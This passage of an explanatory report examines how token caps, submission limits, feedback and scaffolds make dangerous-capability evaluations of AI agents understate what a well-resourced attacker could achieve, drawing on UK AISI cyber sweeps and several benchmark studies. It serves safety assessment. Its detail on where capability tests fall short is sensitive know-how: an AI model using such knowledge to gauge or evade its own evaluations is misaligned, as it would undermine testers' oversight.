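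Even with the token cap in place, UK AISI had almost run out of tasks hard enough to tell models apart. Its suite had six tasks longer than eight hours, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the cap. METR (2026), in its review of ways to measure agents, accepts using a fixed budget to keep tests hard enough, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them.

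The 4.7-month trend therefore describes progress at a particular budget. It may be sound for comparing models, but it understates what an attacker could do, by a margin that may vary between models.

### From 2 hours to 14

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Someone who saw only the lower figures would think these models were limited to tasks an expert could finish in a morning.

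The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour estimate lies beyond anything UK AISI tested unless it had added longer tasks by July. UK AISI obtained the estimate with a penalised logistic fit, which adds a term that discourages extreme values. The penalty gives a finite horizon even when a model almost never fails, but the estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The increase itself is well supported, because any reasonable fit gives a longer horizon to a model that solves more tasks, but its sevenfold size is much less certain.

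The larger budget also made progress look faster. For frontier models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, a trend's steepness is the number of doublings per month, so a 60% steeper trend divides the doubling time by 1.6. A doubling time of ten months would fall to just over six. UK AISI does not apply the 60% to its earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, and the two figures should not be combined, because the earlier estimate goes back to late 2024 and did not include the models that later broke the trend.

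A higher cap steepens the trend only if newer models gain a larger multiple than older ones. If 50 million tokens multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the whole line would move up and keep its slope. UK AISI's two examples, a sixfold and a sevenfold gain, are close together, so most of the steepening must come from models that gained less. There are also few frontier models in one year, so a single unusual one could change the slope noticeably. In the May post, leaving out any one model moved the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

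### How many tokens a longer task needs

Small budgets shorten time horizons partly because agents need more tokens for longer tasks. UK AISI compared the time a human needs for each task with the fewest tokens any observed agent had used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software engineering tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tokens rose with human time in both sets. Since this was true even of the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, UK AISI argues that the tasks themselves require a minimum number of tokens, and that agents' inefficiency does not fully explain the pattern.

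It describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by that factor raised to a fixed exponent. UK AISI does not state which quantity carries the exponent. It plots tokens against human time, so the natural reading is

tokens ∝ (human time)^*b*, with *b* between 0.7 and 1.0

If the exponent applies to human time, a task that takes humans ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If it instead applies to tokens, so that human time ∝ tokens^*b*, the same task needs 10 to 27 times as many.

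UK AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. The table compares these figures with both readings, using a 40-hour working week.

| | Increase in tokens, one minute to one hour | Increase in tokens, one hour to one week |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent applies to human time | 18 to 60 times | 13 to 40 times |
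| Exponent applies to tokens | 60 to 350 times | 40 to 190 times |
| UK AISI's round figures | about 1,000 times | about 1,000 times |

The round figures are probably meant only as orders of magnitude, because they do not fit the natural reading. Even a generous interpretation, with 9,000 tokens for a minute and 2 million for an hour, gives a factor of about 220. That factor would be possible if the exponent applied to tokens. A full factor of 1,000 would not fit either reading.

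The round figures also fit poorly with other results from UK AISI. Mythos Preview solved six tasks that would take humans more than eight hours, using at most 2.5 million tokens on each, which is about what the round figures allow for a single hour. By contrast, The Last Ones, an estimated 20 hours of human work, took at least 30 million tokens, or at least 1.5 million per hour. UK AISI says the variation around the trend is significant. Its human times are also uncertain, because it timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

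Using the successful run that needed the smallest budget introduces two further biases, in opposite directions. Many agents solve an easy task, so its minimum is taken over many runs, which are likely to include a lucky one, while a hard task that only one agent solved has a single run to choose from. This makes hard tasks seem to need relatively more budget and the relation look steeper than it is. But tasks that no agent solved within the budget are missing from the data, and these probably include many of the tasks that need the largest budgets, which makes the relation look flatter.

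Two other comparisons of human time and tokens disagree about the exponent. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, finds that models' time horizons rise as their horizons in reasoning tokens to the power 0.85. A time horizon ten times as long therefore corresponds to about 15 times as many tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens models spent per correct answer on mathematical programming problems with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For most models, tokens rose more slowly than human time. That analysis includes only problems on which the model was moderately reliable, and neither study tested agents on cyber tasks. Together they suggest that the exponent varies with the kind of work, so a rule fitted to one set of tasks may give a poor budget for another.

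The time a task takes humans predicts only on average how many tokens an agent will need, which limits how much this relation can explain about time horizons. Some short tasks can need large budgets too, so small budgets do not always cut off the longest tasks first. Mythos Preview already solved the six longest tasks in the May suite every time at 2.5 million tokens. Any gain it made on that suite at 50 million must therefore have come from shorter tasks that took it more tokens.

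### Greenblatt and Ord on what the extra compute buys

Longer tasks tend to take more tokens, so all these curves could rise with budget for two reasons. A larger budget may make an agent more likely to succeed at a given task, or the test may include long tasks that take a lot of work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and the philosopher Toby Ord have debated how much of recent AI progress each reason explains. They were discussing METR's time horizons for software tasks, before UK AISI published its sweeps, but their arguments also apply to the sweeps.

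In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asks whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. He divides the cost of a task at a given time horizon by the hours a person would need for it. Reading from a METR chart, he puts GPT-5 at about $13 per human hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour for two-hour tasks; $120 is also his hourly figure for a human software engineer. At those rates, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task costs $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Across the models on the chart, longer horizons tended to go with higher hourly costs. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that cannot keep rising. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, another of his essays, argues more broadly for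 the importance of inference compute.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, replies that rising costs alone do not show this. An agent that does a one-hour task for $5 and a ten-hour task for $50 costs ten times as much for the longer task, but so does a person. He would reserve the term "inference scaling" for cases where the cost rises as a share of what a person would charge, such as spending $50 on the one-hour task to make the agent succeed. He expects an agent's cost to stay proportional to task length up to a certain length, after which each further gain costs more and more. He thinks better models mainly extend this proportional range. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came this way, with some exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented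 data, so they illustrate the distinction but do not test it.

In the comments on Greenblatt's post, Ord noted that in METR's actual curves, time horizons seemed to rise much faster than cost at small budgets, in some cases as roughly the fifth power of cost. He also noted that the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so a newer model was cheaper than an older one at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Greenblatt answered that METR had drawn the curves by cutting long runs short, which can make agents look worse at small budgets. He gave the example of GPT-5, which often completed part of a task only when its budget was nearly gone. Ord agreed that this was a good point.

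Given this concession, the hourly costs Ord read from the chart are upper limits. GPT-5, his clearest example of rising costs, is also the model for which Greenblatt's objection is strongest. Ord had warned that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models might be too high. But Greenblatt has not shown that costs stayed proportional to task length. Showing this would require runs in which the agents aim to do their best at each budget, and he said that METR might run such a test at some point.

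In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, partly agrees with both sides. It agrees with Greenblatt that harder tasks often need more steps by their nature, but also stresses that someone has to pay for those steps every time an agent does the task, whereas a developer pays for training once.

UK AISI's figures allow a rough application of Greenblatt's test. From the lower cap to the higher one, the budget grew by a factor of 20 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 7. The budget per hour of human work at the horizon therefore nearly tripled, from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. By this measure, longer tasks account for most of the budget increase, and the rest is extra compute for the same amount of work. This split is approximate because it is based on caps, and an agent may spend far less than its cap.

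The cyber runs cost far less than human work, although Ord worries that agents may soon cost as much as people. At $120 per hour, 14 hours of human work cost $1,680. UK AISI's March runs, which had the same 50-million-token cap, cost less than $60 each. Newer models may cost more per token, but even at ten times the price, a run would cost little more than a third as much as the human work. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens than older ones on the cyber tasks they could solve, which fits Greenblatt's view that models are becoming more efficient as well as more capable.

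The difference between the two accounts matters to a safety assessor because they imply different costs for longer attacks. If cost is proportional to task length, an attack that would take an expert 100 hours needs about five times the budget of a 20-hour one. If doubling the time horizon instead takes eight times the compute, as Greenblatt thinks possible in some easily checked domains, the longer attack would need about 125 times the budget.

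## One test procedure applied to seven benchmarks

The cyber sweeps do not show whether agents gain as much from large budgets on other kinds of work. Comparing published scores cannot answer this question, because testers use different scaffolds, limits and scoring rules, any of which could explain a difference between two benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues therefore applied a single procedure to five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also reanalysed results that UK AISI had already collected, using a very similar procedure, on its capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

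### The procedure

The main experiment covered six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. The oldest came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026.

On three of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, the agent works with tools. It answers each FrontierMath problem with a short program that returns the solution. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the model works without tools. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. McFadyen and colleagues removed its multiple-choice questions, since an agent with many submissions could try every option. On HealthBench, the model replies to medical conversations, and a language model grades the replies against criteria written by doctors.

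All the models used the same simple scaffold. The token cap ranged from 5 million per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and a model could spend up to 16,000 tokens on reasoning per turn. Compaction began when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A model could make up to 999 submissions per attempt. After each one, the scaffold prompted it to consider whether its approach was likely to be correct, then refine its answer or try something substantially different.

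Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks five times under each of two feedback conditions, for a total of 23,880 attempts. In the first condition, the scaffold told the agent only that its answer had been saved. In the second, called oracle feedback, the scaffold told the agent whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended with the first fully correct answer.

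Most failed attempts ended long before the token cap. The scaffold stopped an attempt if the agent submitted three or more answers in a row that a small language model judged to be equivalent. This rule saves money on stuck agents, but it also limits them further. Among attempts that failed despite oracle feedback, only 1% on SWE-Bench Pro had used their whole budget, compared with 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 14% on FrontierMath and 39% on Terminal-Bench, and the rest ended after the agent had started to repeat itself.

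### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their cap with success at the budget other testers typically allow. Where published budgets varied, they used the top of the range as the baseline. The table gives the average gain over the six models, followed by the spread after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
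|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The raw gains are hard to compare because the budget grew by factors ranging from 1.4 on Terminal-Bench to 625 on HealthBench. METR (2026) suggests that testers report the marginal return to spending where returns do not level off. The last column does this by dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

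On this measure, scores rise with budget almost as strongly on Terminal-Bench as on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that software engineering benchmarks have little to gain beyond the usual budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on Terminal-Bench is small mostly because 7.3 million tokens is already close to 10 million. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap, by the one-point threshold the study used for the cyber tasks. If the rate held, 100 million tokens would add about nine more points, but a rate measured over such a short range is a weak basis for a forecast.

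The FrontierMath result is the least certain. With twelve tasks, a gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 tasks. Gains also varied widely between models, with a spread nearly as large as the average. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen some of the tasks in training, because they are public.

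On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without it. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Raising the token cap from 16 million to 30 million with this scaffold made almost no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. But so few failed attempts reached 30 million tokens that the result provides little evidence of what an agent could achieve by working productively through that many.

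### A gain of 25% or of one point

In its July 2026 post on the same research, UK AISI gives a very different impression of the software tasks. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but the gains in the table are 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The post starts at 1 million tokens, close to the bottom of the published range for Terminal-Bench (932,000 to 7.3 million). The range for SWE-Bench Pro is 473,000 to 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues started at the top of each range, so they left out the gains agents make within it.

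The two sources probably also use different units, since UK AISI does not say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. Its post also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, for budgets up to 5 million tokens. But in the paper, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added only 11.9 points on average on that benchmark, or 15.5 with oracle feedback. A capability curve never falls, so the last part of the rise cannot be larger than the whole. If both sources average over the same runs, the 22% must be a relative increase, and the 25% probably is too. The models solved about two-thirds of the software tasks at the highest budgets, so a relative increase of 25% would mean a rise from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points.

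Gaps of 13 points and one point can both be correct for testers who normally use different token budgets. The top of the Terminal-Bench range, 7.3 million tokens, is the number that agents had used after 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any task. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so 7.3 million tokens is a generous starting budget for most of the benchmark. Anthropic allowed 1 million tokens per task when it tested Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench. An average "typical budget" may not match any actual test, so anyone who wants to know how far a published score understates an agent has to look up the limits used for that score.

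### What newer models do better

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models could not, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Requiring two successes excludes most lucky ones.
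- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task within its reach.

They then estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date for tasks of average difficulty. The table converts their estimates into the difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark. The capture-the-flag figures come from the ten models that UK AISI had tested separately.

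| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

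Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, both improved most on the harder tasks. METR similarly sees some reason to think that new models can get certain scores that an earlier model could hardly have achieved at any budget. If so, nobody can estimate a new model's success at a large budget from an old model's curve by assuming that the new model does the same work on a smaller budget.

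Efficiency is harder to measure because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues controlled for this by looking only at tasks that every model could solve. Newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks. For capture-the-flag, 27 of the 71 tasks met this condition, and the reduction in tokens shrank from 75% to 60%.

The line between reach and reliability is less sharp than it looks in the table. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt will succeed two or more times in ten attempts only 9% of the time, so the task will usually count as out of reach. If a newer model solves it half the time, the task counts as newly reached, although the older model could sometimes solve it.

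UK AISI says that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones do, but the evidence for this varies between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose after the model had started to solve tasks, and calculated the rank correlation between steepness and release date. This correlation is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one, and around 0 if age makes no difference. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the capture-the-flag result is by far the strongest.

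These averages also hide declines on individual tasks. UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An assessor interested in one particular harmful task therefore cannot assume that the latest model is the most capable at it.

### Second answers and feedback

In the survey of published test set-ups, every source that reported a submission limit for these five benchmarks allowed only one. McFadyen and colleagues found that this limit misses successes on all five. The table compares success on the first submission with success after all submissions, where an attempt counts as successful if any answer was right.

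| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Overall increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 1.71× |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 1.40× |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 1.27× |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 1.19× |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 1.11× |

On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added about 14 points on average, while raising the token budget from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. A tester who allows 250 turns but only one answer may therefore underestimate an agent far more by limiting submissions than by limiting turns.

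A few more submissions are usually enough to get most of the gain. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, agents made 90% of the total gain within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13, mostly short attempts at an answer. On Terminal-Bench they needed 14 without feedback but five with it.

Oracle feedback made agents more likely to eventually succeed on Humanity's Last Exam and, to a lesser extent, SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the differences in the table were too small to distinguish from chance. Successful agents with feedback did not make fewer submissions than those without it, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro they made slightly more. This suggests that feedback helped mainly by keeping agents working on problems they would otherwise have considered finished.

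The gains without feedback do not show that agents could recognise their own correct answers. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among an agent's answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

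### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among several. UK AISI calls these serial and parallel uses of compute. A long attempt gives the agent time to explore and correct mistakes, while several short ones give it fresh starts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with the best of ten attempts using a tenth of it each. They simulated the short attempts by truncating long ones.

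| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

At the full cap, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt on every benchmark, but on the three that involve tools, the advantage appeared only near the cap. With a total of 2 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, for example, each of the ten attempts would get 200,000, and one long attempt would do better. Splitting the budget helps once each part is large enough for the agent to make progress. That takes only a few thousand or tens of thousands of tokens on the question benchmarks, but between 2 and 3 million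 on SWE-Bench Pro.

A few different results could change the small differences in this table. On FrontierMath, six models and twelve tasks make 72 combinations, and the 2.8-point difference corresponds to two of them.

The large gain on HealthBench has a different weakness, which is noisy grading. McFadyen and colleagues counted a reply as successful if it scored above 0.38, the median of the best scores across all attempts. They compared the grader with two stronger models, using the replies on which those two roughly agreed. The grader overrated 17% of these replies by more than 0.2 and underrated 18% by more than 0.2. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average. But when one success in ten is enough, a single overrated reply can create a false success, and underrating other replies does not cancel it. If the errors were independent, ten replies would have an 84%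 chance of including at least one overrated by more than 0.2. The actual chance is lower because errors cluster on certain questions, but the HealthBench gains from further submissions and further attempts are probably both too high.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks. The correlation with release date was strongest on Terminal-Bench, at −0.73, and weakest on SWE-Bench Pro, at −0.33. This is partly because newer models score higher, and a model that solves 90% of tasks in one attempt can gain at most ten points from restarts. But GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. High scores cannot explain these losses, which mean that the models solved some tasks late in a long attempt that none of the ten shorter attempts would have solved.

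Newer models thus tend to gain more from long attempts on the benchmarks that involve tools, and less from restarts. A tester who compensates for a small token cap by making many attempts will understate the newest models' abilities most. Ten attempts of 1 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 10 million, but they may show less of what a recent model can do.

### Why some benchmarks respond more than others

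UK AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can on cyber tasks. When feedback is weak or absent, the agent cannot tell whether a revision is an improvement.

Several results fit this explanation. Agents gained steadily on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where they can run programs. The scaffold's feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where agents have no tools. It made no significant difference to eventual success on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because the agent could already get most of the same information itself.

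SWE-Bench Pro fits less well. Agents can run code there too, yet a larger token budget hardly helped. One possible reason is that the benchmark grades with its own tests, and an agent may pass the tests it wrote itself but miss something the official ones require. Oracle feedback did help on SWE-Bench Pro, which supports this explanation. Another possible reason is that the comparison started at 16 million tokens, which was already enough for nearly every task these models could solve.

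The HealthBench results also fit this explanation poorly. If agents levelled off only because they could not judge their replies, telling them their score should have helped, but it made no clear difference. An agent cannot see from a total score which criteria it missed, so the feedback may have been too vague to act on. McFadyen and colleagues also consider that the models may lack the medical knowledge, the grader may not reward further improvements, or the scaffold may not suit the task.

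A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is the length of the work. A model can answer a medical question in a few hundred words and then has little left to do. Taking over a network or building a piece of software takes many steps, each of which uses tokens even when nothing goes wrong. UK AISI's comparison of human time with tokens also supports this explanation. McFadyen and colleagues did not vary the length of the work and the quality of feedback independently, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

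### Compute beyond the training range

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, looks for part of the answer in how developers train their models. Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error on many tasks, and developers limit how much compute a model uses on each one. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a training task. If it is later given a million, it may be unable to make use of the rest, so that its performance levels off at around 100,000. Or it may keep using tokens productively well beyond the amounts it used in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

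A few unusually long training tasks should not change the answer, so he defines the training limit, *N*, as the level of compute per task below which 99% of all training compute was spent. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope, *p*, compares the actual gain beyond *N* with the gain that the earlier part of the curve would predict. If *f*(*C*) is the performance that the earlier trend predicts at compute *C*, then

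actual performance at *C* = *f*(*N*) + *p* × (*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*))

Say a model solves 40% of tasks at *N*, and the earlier trend predicts 60% at 100 times *N*. If the model solves 50% there, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 0 means that compute beyond the training limit doesn't help, and a slope of 1 means that the limit makes no difference.

Tillman expects high ceilings in domains such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where an agent can easily recognise partial progress. This partly overlaps with UK AISI's explanation, but adds a reason the pattern could change. If developers improve how models manage context or work in teams, or if models get better at noticing small improvements in quality, extrapolation could spread to kinds of work where larger budgets now help little.

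His evidence is indirect. He considers it fairly well established that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, stopped improving at around their training limits. He thinks developers began to master extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. But as he acknowledges, people outside the companies don't know how much compute a model used per task in training. They can see that a curve is still rising at 10 million tokens, but they can't tell whether the training limit was 100,000 or 20 million.

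The benchmark results are compatible with his hypothesis but do not test it. On FrontierMath, older models levelled off earlier and newer ones generally kept improving, as expected if extrapolation is a recent development. But the same pattern would appear if developers had trained the newer models on longer tasks, so that 10 million tokens fell within their training range. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would need to get *N* from the developer and run the model at several multiples of it.

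The answer affects how large a test budget has to be. If models stop improving at *N*, a developer can set the cap there and expect to see nearly everything that longer attempts would reveal. If they keep improving past *N*, the training limit gives no such assurance. Tillman believes the ceiling will in many cases be a thousand to a million times *N*, or that there will be none. He offers no measurement of a ceiling that high, and a test at a thousand times the training limit would cost more than most testers could pay. He expects this to make dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate.

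## Experiments that change the scaffold

The budget sweeps varied the number of tokens but kept the scaffold much the same. A well-resourced actor can also rewrite the scaffold, which changes how much useful work an agent gets out of each token.

### How a scaffold changes what a budget buys

Memory management has the most direct effect. The agent in the earlier example adds 1,000 tokens per turn and uses up 2.5 million tokens in about 70 turns. If the scaffold replaces the conversation with a 2,000-token summary whenever it reaches 20,000 tokens, the agent re-reads much less and gets about 200 turns from the same cap, even counting the tokens spent on summaries. Whether the extra turns help depends on what the summaries leave out.

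Other scaffolds use more tokens on each turn. In Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. If this takes nine calls per turn and each call reads the whole conversation, 2.5 million tokens last for about 23 turns instead of 70. The design is worthwhile if it prevents enough bad actions. A planner-executor scaffold uses its extra tokens only at the start, when the model writes a plan without using any tools. The model then carries out the plan in a fresh conversation.

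Agents often submit an answer with most of their budget unused. A scaffold can prompt the agent to continue, or it can start a new attempt and keep the result that scores best.

The effect of a scaffold is hard to separate from the effect of a budget. If a scaffold generates four proposals per action, a higher score may come from the extra compute rather than the design. Higher token use may also result from success. In a game with several levels, an agent that gets past the second level keeps playing, so it uses more tokens. Giving both scaffolds the same cap does not solve the problem, because one may use far more of it than the other. The clearest evidence that a scaffold helps is a higher score with fewer tokens.

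### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 provides such evidence. It is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with human players.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold. That scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model used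 about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in a high score for its own model, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve reasoning between turns and compact long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The table shows the scores and total costs, to the nearest $100, at each reasoning setting.

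| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

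The Provider Adapter produced higher scores at lower cost at every setting, so extra spending cannot explain the improvement. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

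Within the Standard harness, the cheapest runs also scored highest. More reasoning before each action probably prevented enough wasted actions to offset its cost. Someone who looked only at total cost could conclude from these runs that spending more makes Astra worse.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare developers fairly, and because it believes a future general AI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is better for estimating what an actor could do with Astra, since OpenAI recommends the same memory settings to its customers. The size of the gap may differ in other work, because almost everything the agent knows in these games comes from its own earlier moves, whereas an agent working on software can reread the files.

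### A scaffold that scores higher and costs more

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested four versions of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. He told the baseline agent to keep working until it had finished. He told the stop-and-report agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure. Each time it did, a script replied with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary, but no advice about the game. The third version added a script that restarted the level after a lost game, which the agent had to do itself in the first two versions. The fourth used a scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3, which sorts the agent's records by level and attempt and requires the agent to keep a written account of how the game works. None of the versions gave the agent extra rules or solutions.

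The table gives the average score, followed by token use in millions. Rodionov weighted the tokens roughly by price, so an output token counts six times as much as a fresh input token and sixty times as much as a stored one.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
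| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

Score and token use rise together from left to right in every row. Rodionov says his experiments cannot separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional or differently allocated compute. But the rows allow a rough comparison, and for GPT-5.5, more reasoning raised the score with fewer tokens than the restart script did. At high effort, scripted restarts brought the score to 45.9% and used 42.2 million tokens. The baseline scaffold at a higher effort setting scored 50.5% with 16.1 million. With GPT-5.6 Sol, moving from extra high to maximum effort added 19 points to the baseline score and slightly reduced token use.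 The specialised scaffold still scored highest at every setting, so more reasoning did not make it redundant.

Each figure is an average of two or three runs through the 25 games, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Stop-and-report also improved the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a set of maze games. On Terminal-Bench the change ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, so an instruction that helps an agent explore an unfamiliar game evidently does little for command-line work.

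### Specialised and general scaffolds

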